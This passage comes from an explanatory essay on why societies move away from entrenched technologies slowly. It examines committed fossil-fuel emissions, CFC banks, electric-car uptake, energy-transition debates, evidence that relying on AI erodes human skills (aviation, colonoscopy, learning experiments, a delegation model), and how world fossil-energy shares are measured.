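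Tong and colleagues, who include Davis and Caldeira, repeated the exercise for equipment in use at the end of 2018. They combined records of power stations, industrial plants and vehicles with historical lifetimes and rates of use. Although the world had burned fossil fuel for eight more years, the total had risen to 658 billion tonnes because companies and households had bought so much new equipment. Power stations planned or under construction would add another 188 billion tonnes.

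Electricity accounted for 54% of the 658 billion tonnes of committed emissions. Industry and road transport each emitted about 6 billion tonnes in 2018, but industry's committed emissions were 162 billion tonnes, compared with 64 billion for all transport. The main reason is that vehicles last about a third as long as industrial equipment. The age of equipment matters as much as its lifetime. The average coal plant was 11 years old in China and almost 40 in the United States, and China accounted for 41% of the world's committed emissions.

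When Tong and colleagues did their study, the world could emit another 420–580 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a 50–66% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. They therefore concluded that meeting the target would require building no new fossil-fuel equipment and closing some existing plants early, unless owners fitted carbon capture or someone removed carbon dioxide from the air.

Smith, Forster and colleagues (2019) were more hopeful in *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming*. They estimated a 64% chance that existing equipment had not already committed the world to passing 1.5°C, according to Inside Climate News' *How Much Global Warming Is Fossil Fuel Infrastructure Locking In?*. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the hopeful result required an immediate end to the construction of fossil-fuel equipment, which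 did not happen, and, as Tong and colleagues note, strong action on other causes of warming.

Tong and colleagues also estimated where early closure would lose the least equipment value per tonne of emissions avoided. Power stations and industrial plants accounted for more than three quarters of committed emissions but only about $5 trillion of the equipment's total value of $22 trillion. That is about $10 of equipment for each tonne of future carbon dioxide. For transport it is more than $200, because there are so many vehicles and each will emit for only a short time. These figures leave out the cost of replacements, so they are useful mainly for ranking the options.

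### Plants that live longer but run less

The projection of 658 billion tonnes assumes that past patterns continue, and it changes greatly under other assumptions. The total would be about 200 billion tonnes if power stations and factories lasted 20 years and ran at 20% of capacity, and almost 1,500 billion if they lasted 60 years and ran at 80%. Changing plant lifetimes by five years, or utilization by about nine percentage points, changes the total by 70–100 billion tonnes.

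In the Tsinghua update, which covers equipment up to 2021, plants less than 20 years old made up 59% of the world's fuel-burning power capacity, about 57% of its steelmaking capacity and 67% of its cement capacity. The remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C has shrunk much faster than the equipment has aged. Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) puts it at 170 billion tonnes, and Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts it at 130 billion for an even chance of meeting the limit. Extending the life of plants by five years could use up more than half of the lower estimate.

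Coal plants have recently been staying open longer but running less. *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* (Global Energy Monitor, 2026) reports that companies opened 97.4 gigawatts of new coal plants in 2025, the second-highest total on record, and that owners in much of the world delayed closing old ones. One new unit completed South Africa's Kusile power station, which was due to start up in 2011. If that unit lasts 40 years, it will run until 2065. *New data insights* (Hummer, 2026) reports that retirements were still at a global low in mid-2026. Yet coal-fired electricity generation fell by 0.6% worldwide in 2025, because wind and solar met most or all of the new demand in China and India. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that emissions from the whole power sector fell by 0.9%.

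Use of a technology can therefore fall well before its equipment disappears. But a coal plant that a country keeps as backup can restart when gas becomes expensive or demand jumps, so falling use is weaker evidence of a lasting reversal than demolition.

### CFC banks

CFC emissions also continued after production stopped, because refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam still contained the gas. This stored gas, which scientists call a bank, leaks out as the products age or are broken up. A refrigerator may lose most of its gas when it is scrapped, while foam in a wall can release CFCs slowly for as long as the building stands. A bank that leaked 3% of its contents a year would still hold about half of them after 23 years and a fifth after 50.

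*Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate* (Lickley et al., 2020) found that the banks of the two main CFCs, meaning the gas still held in equipment and foam, were larger than official assessments had suggested. If nobody recovers this gas, it could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and would add as much warming as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly three months of the world's fossil emissions at the 2025 rate. Workers can drain a discarded refrigerator fairly easily, but removing foam from walls is much more expensive, so much of the gas in foam will probably escape.

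Banks, the gas still held in old equipment and foam, also make a ban harder to police because they leak the same gas that illegal factories emit. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. Old foam was unlikely to have started leaking that much faster. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) traced around half of the rise to eastern China, probably to new production for foam.

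### The slowest linked asset

Machines often need other equipment to work, so they can be replaced only as fast as the slowest part can be supplied. Suppose car makers could replace 5% of a country's cars with electric ones each year, but electricians and grid companies could connect chargers for only 2.5%. The change would take 40 years instead of 20. A driver can buy a car in a day and have a home charger within weeks, but a new substation or transmission line can take years of planning before construction starts.

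The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2025* reports that a new data centre in the United States waits one to three years on average for a grid connection, and up to seven years in northern Virginia. Reported averages for the United Kingdom and parts of Europe are as high as seven or ten years, and Dublin has paused new requests until 2028. An operator may replace the servers in an existing data centre before a new one nearby is connected.

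Projects already under way further slow any change of direction. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) estimates that earlier decisions had settled about three quarters of the $3.4 trillion the world would invest in energy in 2026. The conflict in the Middle East could therefore have little effect on that year's spending, even though the agency regards it as part of the largest threat to energy security in history.

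Links between technologies can also speed up the end of an old one. As petrol cars become rarer, some filling stations will lose too much business to stay open, and the remaining drivers will have to go further for fuel. Some will presumably give up a working car sooner as a result.

### Norway's electric cars

Norway has replaced petrol and diesel cars faster than any other country. Electric cars rose from about 3% of new sales in 2012 to 96% in 2025. The government exempted them from the heavy taxes on other new cars, including, for many years, the 25% value-added tax, and let their drivers pay lower tolls and use bus lanes. Norway also already had much of what drivers needed to charge at home. Most homes used electric heating, so they had strong grid connections, and many had a private parking space with room for a charger.

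Norway's car fleet has changed much more slowly than its new-car sales. Electric cars' annual shares of sales from 2011 to 2025 add up to the equivalent of about six years in which every new car sold was electric. Norwegians buy new cars equal to roughly 5% of the fleet each year, so electric cars should have made up about 30% of the fleet by the end of 2025. The actual figure was just under a third. Even if nobody in Norway ever buys another petrol or diesel car, some will still be on the road in the 2040s unless the government pays to remove them or makes them expensive to run.

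Norway is small and rich and imports its cars, so it could draw on factories that served the whole world. China is a stronger example. Plug-in cars, including hybrids, rose from about 6% of new sales there in 2020 to nearly half in 2024, and Chinese factories made almost all of them. Sales in a very large market can evidently change within a few years when the new product is cheap and good, but the speed at which cars wear out has not changed comparably.

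### How fast can energy transitions go?

Scholars of past energy transitions disagree about how much faster future ones could be. Vaclav Smil, a Canadian energy historian, argues that large transitions take generations. He estimates that coal took about 60 years to grow from 5% to 50% of the world's energy supply. New fuels need mines, pipelines, ports and engines, and users have already paid for the equipment for old fuels.

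Benjamin Sovacool challenged this view in *How Long Will It Take?* (2016). He described ten transitions that each took between one and 16 years and together affected almost a billion people. Indonesia moved tens of millions of households from kerosene stoves to bottled gas in about three years. France raised nuclear power from 4% of its electricity in 1970 to almost 40% in 1982. The Canadian province of Ontario got about a quarter of its electricity from coal in 2003 and none after 2014. Sovacool argued that governments can deliberately bring about transitions much faster than markets did in the past.

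Smil replied in *Examining energy transitions* (2016) that small countries and single devices are a poor guide to the world's energy supply. Arnulf Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet objected to the way Sovacool measured speed in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (2016). They pointed out that a transition looks quick if it is timed only from when sales take off, which usually happens after years of experiment and early investment. In Brazil, for example, cars that run on either petrol or ethanol made up most new sales within about six years of their launch in 2003, but the country had been building up its ethanol industry since 1975.

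Sovacool and Smil disagree largely because they count different things. Sovacool's cases are good evidence that one country can change one type of equipment quickly, especially where the replacement is cheap or fits the existing network, as when a nuclear plant feeds the same power lines as an oil-fired one. Smil's global figures include every kind of equipment in every country, so the slowest users lower the average speed. His evidence is closer to what withdrawing from a general-purpose technology would involve, but it comes mostly from transitions that nobody planned, so it can't show how fast a determined government could go.

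Both sides also spend more time on how quickly new technologies grow than on how quickly old ones disappear. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in September 2024. Carbon charges and pollution rules drove many of the closures, but most of the plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so their owners lost little by closing them. A country whose coal plants are 11 years old would have to write off far more to close them as quickly.

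## The loss of skills that the alternatives need

An alternative technology also needs people who know how to use it. A hospital that goes back to paper during a computer failure will struggle if few of its staff have ever filled in a paper chart. People can lose a skill when a technology does the work for them. This loss, called deskilling, widens the performance gap between the technology and its alternative even if the alternative itself stays the same.

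A society can lose a skill in three ways. People who have the skill get worse at it when they stop practising, as pilots do when they seldom fly by hand. Newcomers never learn it, because the technology already does the work. Organisations throw out the manuals, sell the tools and close the teaching posts.

### Why a gap in training lasts so long

People who once had a skill usually relearn it faster than a beginner learns it. Some Pentagon staff went back to manual work after losing an AI model, and presumably they could do so because they had worked that way until recently. People who never learned the skill need someone to teach them from the start.

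A workforce turns over slowly, like a stock of equipment. Suppose careers last 40 years and employers hire at a steady rate. If they stop teaching a skill for ten years, a quarter of the workforce will never have learned it. If they then teach it to newcomers but retrain nobody, the last untrained workers will retire 50 years after the pause began. If the pause lasts 40 years, every working expert will have retired, and anyone who teaches the skill will have to learn it from books.

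Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people pick up by working beside an expert, and it is hard to learn from books. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which the best experts pass this knowledge to several novices at once. In this model, better automation of entry-level work raises output immediately, but it can lower later growth if it moves novices away from the most productive experts, even when firms hire as many novices as before. Technology that puts more novices beside those experts has the opposite effect. These results are theoretical and depend on how firms reorganise their work.

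### Aircraft factories, cockpits and sextants

The best-known estimate of organisational forgetting comes from the economist Lanier Benkard, who studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000). Factories normally need less labour for each plane as they build more of them. But when orders for the TriStar slumped in the mid-1970s, the labour needed per plane went up. Benkard explained this by letting experience decay:

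Experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes built last month

Benkard estimated δ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, at about 0.96, so only 61% of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year would remain at the end. After two years without production, 37% would be left. Experience with the original TriStar also carried over only partly to a later version. Benkard measured hours of labour, not knowledge, so his estimate includes both skills that workers forgot and experience lost when workers left. It also comes from a company that was still making the product.

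Airline pilots lose some skills much faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane, even if they rarely practised. More of them struggled to keep track of their position without a map display, decide what to do next and recognise a failed instrument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls aviation research the best-established template for thinking about deskilling.

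Manual skills can weaken too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Automation is only part of the explanation, since long-haul pilots also make far fewer landings.

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s because satellite navigation seemed to have replaced it. The academy brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system. Officers who had learned the method before the academy dropped it were still serving, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. The Navy was restoring the method as a fallback, and its ships continued to use satellite navigation. A few hours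 of lessons may be enough to preserve a method, but they do not produce expert navigators.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The most discussed field evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Four centres in Poland began using it routinely at the end of 2021, but their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the change. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). This six-point fall has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way.

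Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so this would be a case of experienced people getting worse. But Margondai and colleagues summarise serious objections. Patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor can find, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Nineteen doctors is also a small group. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, although advanced growths are rarer and a study of this size could easily miss a change in them.

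The study's results with AI suggest that something besides skill had changed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Since many trials have found that AI raises detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also busier, with 795 colonoscopies counted before the change and 1,382 after it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, likewise treats the result as a single before-and-after comparison that raises a hypothesis.

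A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing what happens when doctors lose access to AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. In the three phases, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% for the seven less experienced ones. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

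Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, so they may have been looking less carefully out of habit, and the habit may fade once they stop using AI. A temporary lapse of attention would matter to patients, but it would be a small obstacle to giving up AI. One weakness of the Norwegian trial is that three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Another is that this group was gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

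Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. They also found no decline in detection over three years in the rooms without AI. The little evidence on newcomers is encouraging too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors in Poland and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later work.

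The evidence that AI causes lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is currently weak. The software may also cause less deskilling than AI systems that do a whole task, because it only highlights areas on the screen while the doctor still steers the camera, examines the bowel and decides what to remove.

### Experiments in which AI does the work

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. About half could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, and the rest worked alone. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People could skip a problem without penalty, so skipping was a measure of giving up.

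| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could pass that test without being able to do fractions themselves. The second experiment screened people with a test before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in how often the groups skipped problems in that experiment could be due to chance.

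In the second experiment, 61% of the people with access to AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have differed in other ways.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or build up with daily use. The people without AI had also just practised a dozen problems, so part of the gap comes from practice that the others missed.

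Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used, and gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the work took place. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The assisted group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

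No participant knew Trio beforehand, so this experiment is evidence about newcomers failing to learn a skill rather than people losing one they had. The results seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the AI assistant. Four programmers who handed over all the coding finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored 24%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

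Shen and Tamkin expected the harm to be larger with agents, which edit code directly and so leave the user less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, one group with an agent and the other with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent group produced more accurate games but understood their own code much less well. Despite starting from better code, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group when they then had to add features without the agent, but they still preferred it.

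People can still build a skill while using AI, though perhaps more slowly. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles and varied the price of AI help. Between the first and last rounds, both without AI, people who never had access to help improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute. Those who could buy it at a low price improved by 1.32, though the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. Learning depended less on how often people asked for help than on how long they first worked on a puzzle alone.

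Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, distinguishes a drop in performance when a tool disappears from a lasting loss of ability, which only a delayed test can detect. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin ran a delayed test. Longer-term studies are scarcer, but Trattner describes a working paper that tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. It estimated that adopting AI raised their homework marks but lowered their closed-book exam marks. That estimate holds only if students who adopted AI at different times were otherwise comparable.

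Earlier tools give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. But a student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can make that decision for them.

### The enrichment paradox

None of these studies lasts long enough to show the effects of decades of dependence. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) try to work these out with a model. The model tracks people's skill (H) and the share of tasks they delegate to AI (D), each on a scale from 0 to 1.

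dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first equation gives the change in skill. Its first term is learning, at rate α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), they learn faster if they already know something (H), and they slow down as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number ε lets people with no skill start learning. The second term is forgetting, which has rate β and grows with delegation.

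The second equation gives the change in delegation. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also copy the people around them, whose average delegation is D̄, and δ is the strength of that social pressure.

With the paper's standard values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, ε = 0.01), people with a skill of 0.8 start to lose skill once they delegate more than about a quarter of their tasks. The AI then looks better by comparison, so they delegate more and lose more skill. The name comes from ecology, where enriching the food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey, much as a better AI destabilises human skill here.

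Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps at different levels of AI capability (K). Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They put the threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply, though changing the other parameters moves it between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. In the equations alone, fully skilled people who delegate nothing can stay that way until K reaches 1. Skill collapses at a lower K only in the simulation, where random variation pushes people out of that state.

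Park and colleagues place real systems on this scale by dividing an AI model's scores on four professional benchmarks by those of human experts. The ratio was 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Newer models would presumably be at or near 1, where complete dependence is the only stable state in the equations.

The paper's main policy claim is that doing a fifth of tasks without AI preserves most human skill, but its results at K = 0.90 do not support this. People in the simulation start with a skill of about 0.8.

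| Tasks done without AI | Final skill | Share of starting skill kept |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.218 | 27% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 38% |
| 30% | 0.418 | 52% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 66% |

Requiring people to do a fifth of tasks without the technology leaves their skill 92% higher than it would be with no requirement, but that baseline is very low. To keep most of their original skill, they need to do about 30% of tasks this way.

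The claim that the loss is practically irreversible also looks wrong. Park and colleagues say that people who start with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to reach a skill level of 0.5, and that a society could need centuries. Solving their first equation with their own values gives about 92 steps, which is also how long complete delegation takes to cut skill from 0.8 to 0.05. In a sensitivity test elsewhere in the paper, recovery takes 78 steps, so the 2,000 figure is probably a mistake. In this model, people stay dependent for as long as they can keep delegating, but they can recover their skills if the AI is gone.

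### Which parts rest on data

Park and colleagues set each forgetting rate to match only one published result, so the match doesn't test the model. The rate for medicine comes from the disputed Polish study. For aviation, they treated a 38% failure rate among pilots on a simulator task as a 38% loss of skill. The rate for education comes from students who scored 17% lower than a control group after using GPT-4, but those students may have learned less rather than forgotten anything.

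The only broader test uses mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fits the scores well with three adjustable parameters. But many things changed in schools over those years, and students didn't have chatbots for nearly all of that time. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot establish a cause.

The threshold, the collapse and the benefits of practice all follow from the form of the equations, which the authors chose. They acknowledge that existing evidence supports the decay rates but that the threshold is a hypothesis. The assumption that people delegate whenever AI is better than they are seems reasonable for office work, but it is less obviously true of things people do for pleasure or pride, such as chess, which people still play although computers have long been better at it.

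### What practice requirements cost

Aviation already has a mild version of the remedy. In safety notices to airlines, the FAA has recommended that pilots fly by hand more often when the workload is low. This causes little disruption, because a plane in calm weather arrives at about the same time either way.

In most work, practice without AI reduces output by the share of tasks done without it multiplied by the fraction of output lost on those tasks. Park and colleagues assume that a day without AI is 20% less productive, so one such day in five would reduce a week's output by 4%. If AI doubles a worker's output, the same schedule reduces weekly output by 10%, and if AI multiplies it by ten, by 18%. Practice days therefore reduce output more as AI improves, and a firm that skips them gains an advantage over one that does not. Practice is likely to decline as dependence grows, unless a regulator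 or an insurer requires it of everyone.

Practising without the technology sometimes puts other people at risk. When the less experienced Norwegian doctors worked without AI, they found a polyp in about eight fewer patients out of every hundred. A hospital that made them practise unaided would give some patients a worse examination. Simulators avoid this problem for pilots, and doctors could practise on recorded procedures, but someone has to build the exercises and pay for staff time.

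An employer could instead have a few people do the work by hand every week. They would preserve the method and could teach others, but they could not take over everyone's work on the day the AI failed. Keeping instructors, manuals and courses costs even less. In the sensitivity test by Park and colleagues, raising ε, the capacity to relearn from almost nothing, from 0.01 to 0.25 shortened recovery from 78 steps to 28.

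Practice also has to cover the skills that fade. After years of automation, the pilots in Casner's study could still control the plane by hand, but many struggled to work out where they were and what had failed. An hour of hand-flying in cruise with the map display on would do little to maintain those navigation and diagnostic skills.

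## Why the fossil share of world energy has fallen so slowly

Fossil energy is the largest general-purpose technology that governments have tried to give up. They signed a global climate treaty in 1992, and in 2023 they agreed to move away from fossil fuels in their energy systems. Coal, oil and gas still supplied 86.2% of the world's energy in 2025. Evans and Nam (2026) report in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* that this share was a record low, but that the world used more of each fuel than in any earlier year. Their figures come from the Energy Institute, which took over BP's energy statistics in 2023.

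Nuclear power helped bring the fossil share down to 91% by 1986, but the next five percentage points took almost 40 years. In the last ten of those years, wind and solar power grew fivefold, while coal use grew by 6%, oil by 9% and gas by 21%. The world used 2.8% more coal in 2025 than in 2014, when coal use had seemed to peak.

The fossil share of world energy can fall while fossil fuel use rises. If fossil fuel use grew from 86 units to 90 and use of all other energy grew from 14 to 20, the fossil share would drop from 86% to 82%. Fossil fuel use is still rising, so the world as a whole has not begun to reverse its dependence on these fuels.

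### Why the share can be 86%, 80% or 74%

The International Energy Agency's figures for the same year put the fossil share lower, at 79.7%. *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) lists 179 exajoules (EJ) of coal, 194 of oil and 149 of gas, which add up to 522 EJ out of a total of 655. An exajoule is roughly the energy in 24 million tonnes of oil.

The Energy Institute's total is just over 600 EJ, and 86.2% of that is about 520 EJ. The Energy Institute and the IEA therefore agree almost exactly on how much fossil fuel the world uses, but differ on how much other energy it uses. The most likely reason is the wood, dung and crop waste that poor households gather and burn. The IEA counts this fuel, but BP left it out because nobody sells it. *Global Energy Outlooks Comparison* (2018), from the American research institute RFF, found that leaving it out made world totals 8–13% lower. The Energy Institute's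 total is now about 8% below the IEA's.

Statisticians also have to decide how to count electricity generated without fuel. A power station might burn 100 units of coal to produce 40 units of electricity, and the statistics record the 100 units of coal. When solar panels produce the same 40 units of electricity, the statistics record 40. Until 2024 the Energy Institute corrected for this with the substitution method, which counts wind, solar and hydropower as the fuel a power station would have burned to produce the same amount of electricity. In an example from Our World in Data, 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of solar electricity counted as 250 TWh under the old method and counts as 100 TWh now.

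The table converts the 2025 figures back, assuming a power station turns 40% of its fuel into electricity. Each source's share comes from DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

| Source | Counted as electricity | Counted as the fuel it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil and gas | 86 | 86 |
| Nuclear | 5 | 5 |
| Hydro, wind and solar | 6 | 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 |
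| Other renewables | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 109 |
| Fossil share | 86% | 79% |

The figure for nuclear power stays the same because the Energy Institute already counts the heat that goes into the power station. Making the same conversion and also including the gathered wood and dung would give a fossil share of about 74%, although the amount of coal, oil and gas is the same in every case.

The change of method can mislead people who compare years. S&P Global's *Fossil fuels 'stubbornly' dominating global energy despite surge in renewables* (2023) gave the Energy Institute's figure for 2022 as about 82%. Readers who compare that with 86% for 2025 could conclude that the fossil share rose, but it fell on any consistent measure.

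### The primary energy fallacy

All these shares refer to primary energy, the energy in fuels and electricity as they enter the system. Final energy is what reaches users, such as the petrol in a tank. Useful energy is what their equipment delivers as movement, heat or cooling. Van der Leun (2026), in *Useful energy demand (IEA)*, quotes IEA estimates for 2025 of 670 EJ of primary energy, 470 EJ of final energy and 275 EJ of useful energy. Power stations, engines and boilers therefore lose about three fifths of what goes in, mostly as waste heat. Transport loses a larger share than average. Evans and Nam cite an estimate that it turns 105 units of energy, nearly all of it oil, into 20 units of service.

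The primary energy fallacy is the belief that clean sources must supply as much energy as the fossil fuels they replace contain. An electric car needs less than a third as much energy as a petrol car, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), so 30 units of electricity can do the work of 100 units of petrol. Even a coal plant with 40% efficiency would burn only 75 units of coal to generate that electricity.

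Correcting the fallacy greatly reduces the estimate of how much clean energy the world has to build, but it lowers the fossil share less than one might expect. Electricity makes up about 22% of final energy. Renewables and nuclear power generated 43% of that electricity in 2025, so clean electricity supplied only about 9% of final energy. Its share of useful energy is higher because electrical equipment wastes little. If that equipment turned 80% of its electricity into useful energy, electricity would provide 30% of all useful energy, and clean electricity about 13%. Fossil fuels generated the rest of the electricity and supplied most of the heat and movement from fuel burned directly, with some coming from wood and other biomass. Fossil fuels probably still provide about three quarters of useful energy.

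Useful energy differs slightly from what people want from it. Van der Leun points out that all the electricity moving a heavy electric SUV on short trips counts as useful, although an electric bicycle could make the same trips with a fraction of the electricity.

### Eight uses of fossil fuel

Fossil fuels have many uses, and the performance gap varies greatly between them. The table gives rough costs at early to mid-2020s fuel prices. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 has since disrupted oil and gas supplies, so the gaps will be smaller where those fuels have become more expensive.

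| Use | Best available alternative | Rough cost gap |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Solar and wind power with batteries | None or negative for most new supply; large for the last part |
| Cars | Battery-electric cars | Often negative in China; 20–30% on the purchase price in Germany and the United States |
| Heating buildings | Heat pumps | Two to four times the price of a gas boiler to install; running costs vary |
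| Steel | Iron made with hydrogen, then an electric furnace | 20–50% per tonne |
| Cement | Capturing and burying the carbon dioxide | 50–100% per tonne |
| Ammonia for fertiliser | Hydrogen made with clean electricity | 50–150% per tonne |
| Plastics | Recycled or plant-based material | Small for some recycled plastics; often double or more for plant-based ones |
| Aviation | Jet fuel from waste oils | Two to four times the price of ordinary jet fuel; more for synthetic fuel |

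The last tenth or so of a country's fossil generation costs far more to replace than the first. Clean electricity is already cheap for most hours of the year. In most countries, a new solar or wind farm produces power for less than a new coal or gas plant, and batteries can store solar power for the evening. The world added almost 110 gigawatts of battery storage in 2025, 40% more than the year before, according to the IEA. But batteries that last a few hours cannot cover two windless weeks in winter.

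A heat pump's running costs compared with a gas boiler's depend on the relative prices of electricity and gas. A heat pump typically delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, while a gas boiler delivers about 0.9 for each unit of gas. The heat pump is cheaper to run when a unit of electricity costs less than about 3.3 times as much as a unit of gas (3 ÷ 0.9). In Britain, electricity has often cost about four times as much. A government can lower that ratio by moving taxes from electricity to gas, which is much easier than inventing a more efficient heat pump.

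In steelmaking, coal supplies heat and removes the oxygen from iron ore. Hydrogen can remove the oxygen instead, but it is expensive to make. If ordinary steel costs $600 a tonne and steel made with hydrogen costs 40% more, the extra $240 would raise the price of a car, which contains roughly a tonne of steel, by less than 1%. But steelmakers sell by the tonne to customers who can buy from a cheaper rival, so few steelmakers will pay the extra $240 unless a rule or a subsidy covers all of them.

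About 60% of the cement industry's carbon dioxide comes from the limestone itself when kilns heat it, so switching to clean heat would not eliminate those emissions. Ammonia and plastics are also difficult because their producers use fossil fuels as raw materials. Natural gas provides hydrogen as well as heat for making ammonia, and fossil carbon becomes part of the plastic. Even with unlimited clean electricity, a country would still need a source of carbon for plastics.

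Airlines need light fuel. A kilogram of jet fuel holds roughly 40 times as much energy as a kilogram of battery, so batteries suit only short flights in small aircraft. Fuel made from used cooking oil works in existing engines, but the supply of that oil is limited. Fuel accounts for about a quarter of an airline's costs. If its price tripled, the airline's total costs would rise by half and some people would presumably fly less, so moving away from jet fuel would be partly a case of relinquishment.

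Demand for fossil fuels is already shifting towards the uses where they are hardest to replace. The IEA reports that petrochemicals and aviation drove the growth in oil use in 2025, while electric cars held back demand for road fuel. In China, power stations, steelworks and cement plants used less coal, but the chemical industry used more, and the country's total hardly changed. Replacing fossil fuels in road transport and electricity could still cut total use substantially, because those markets are so large. The other uses would then make up most of what remained, much as inhalers did once manufacturers had stopped using CFCs in other products.

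### Do new energy sources replace old ones?

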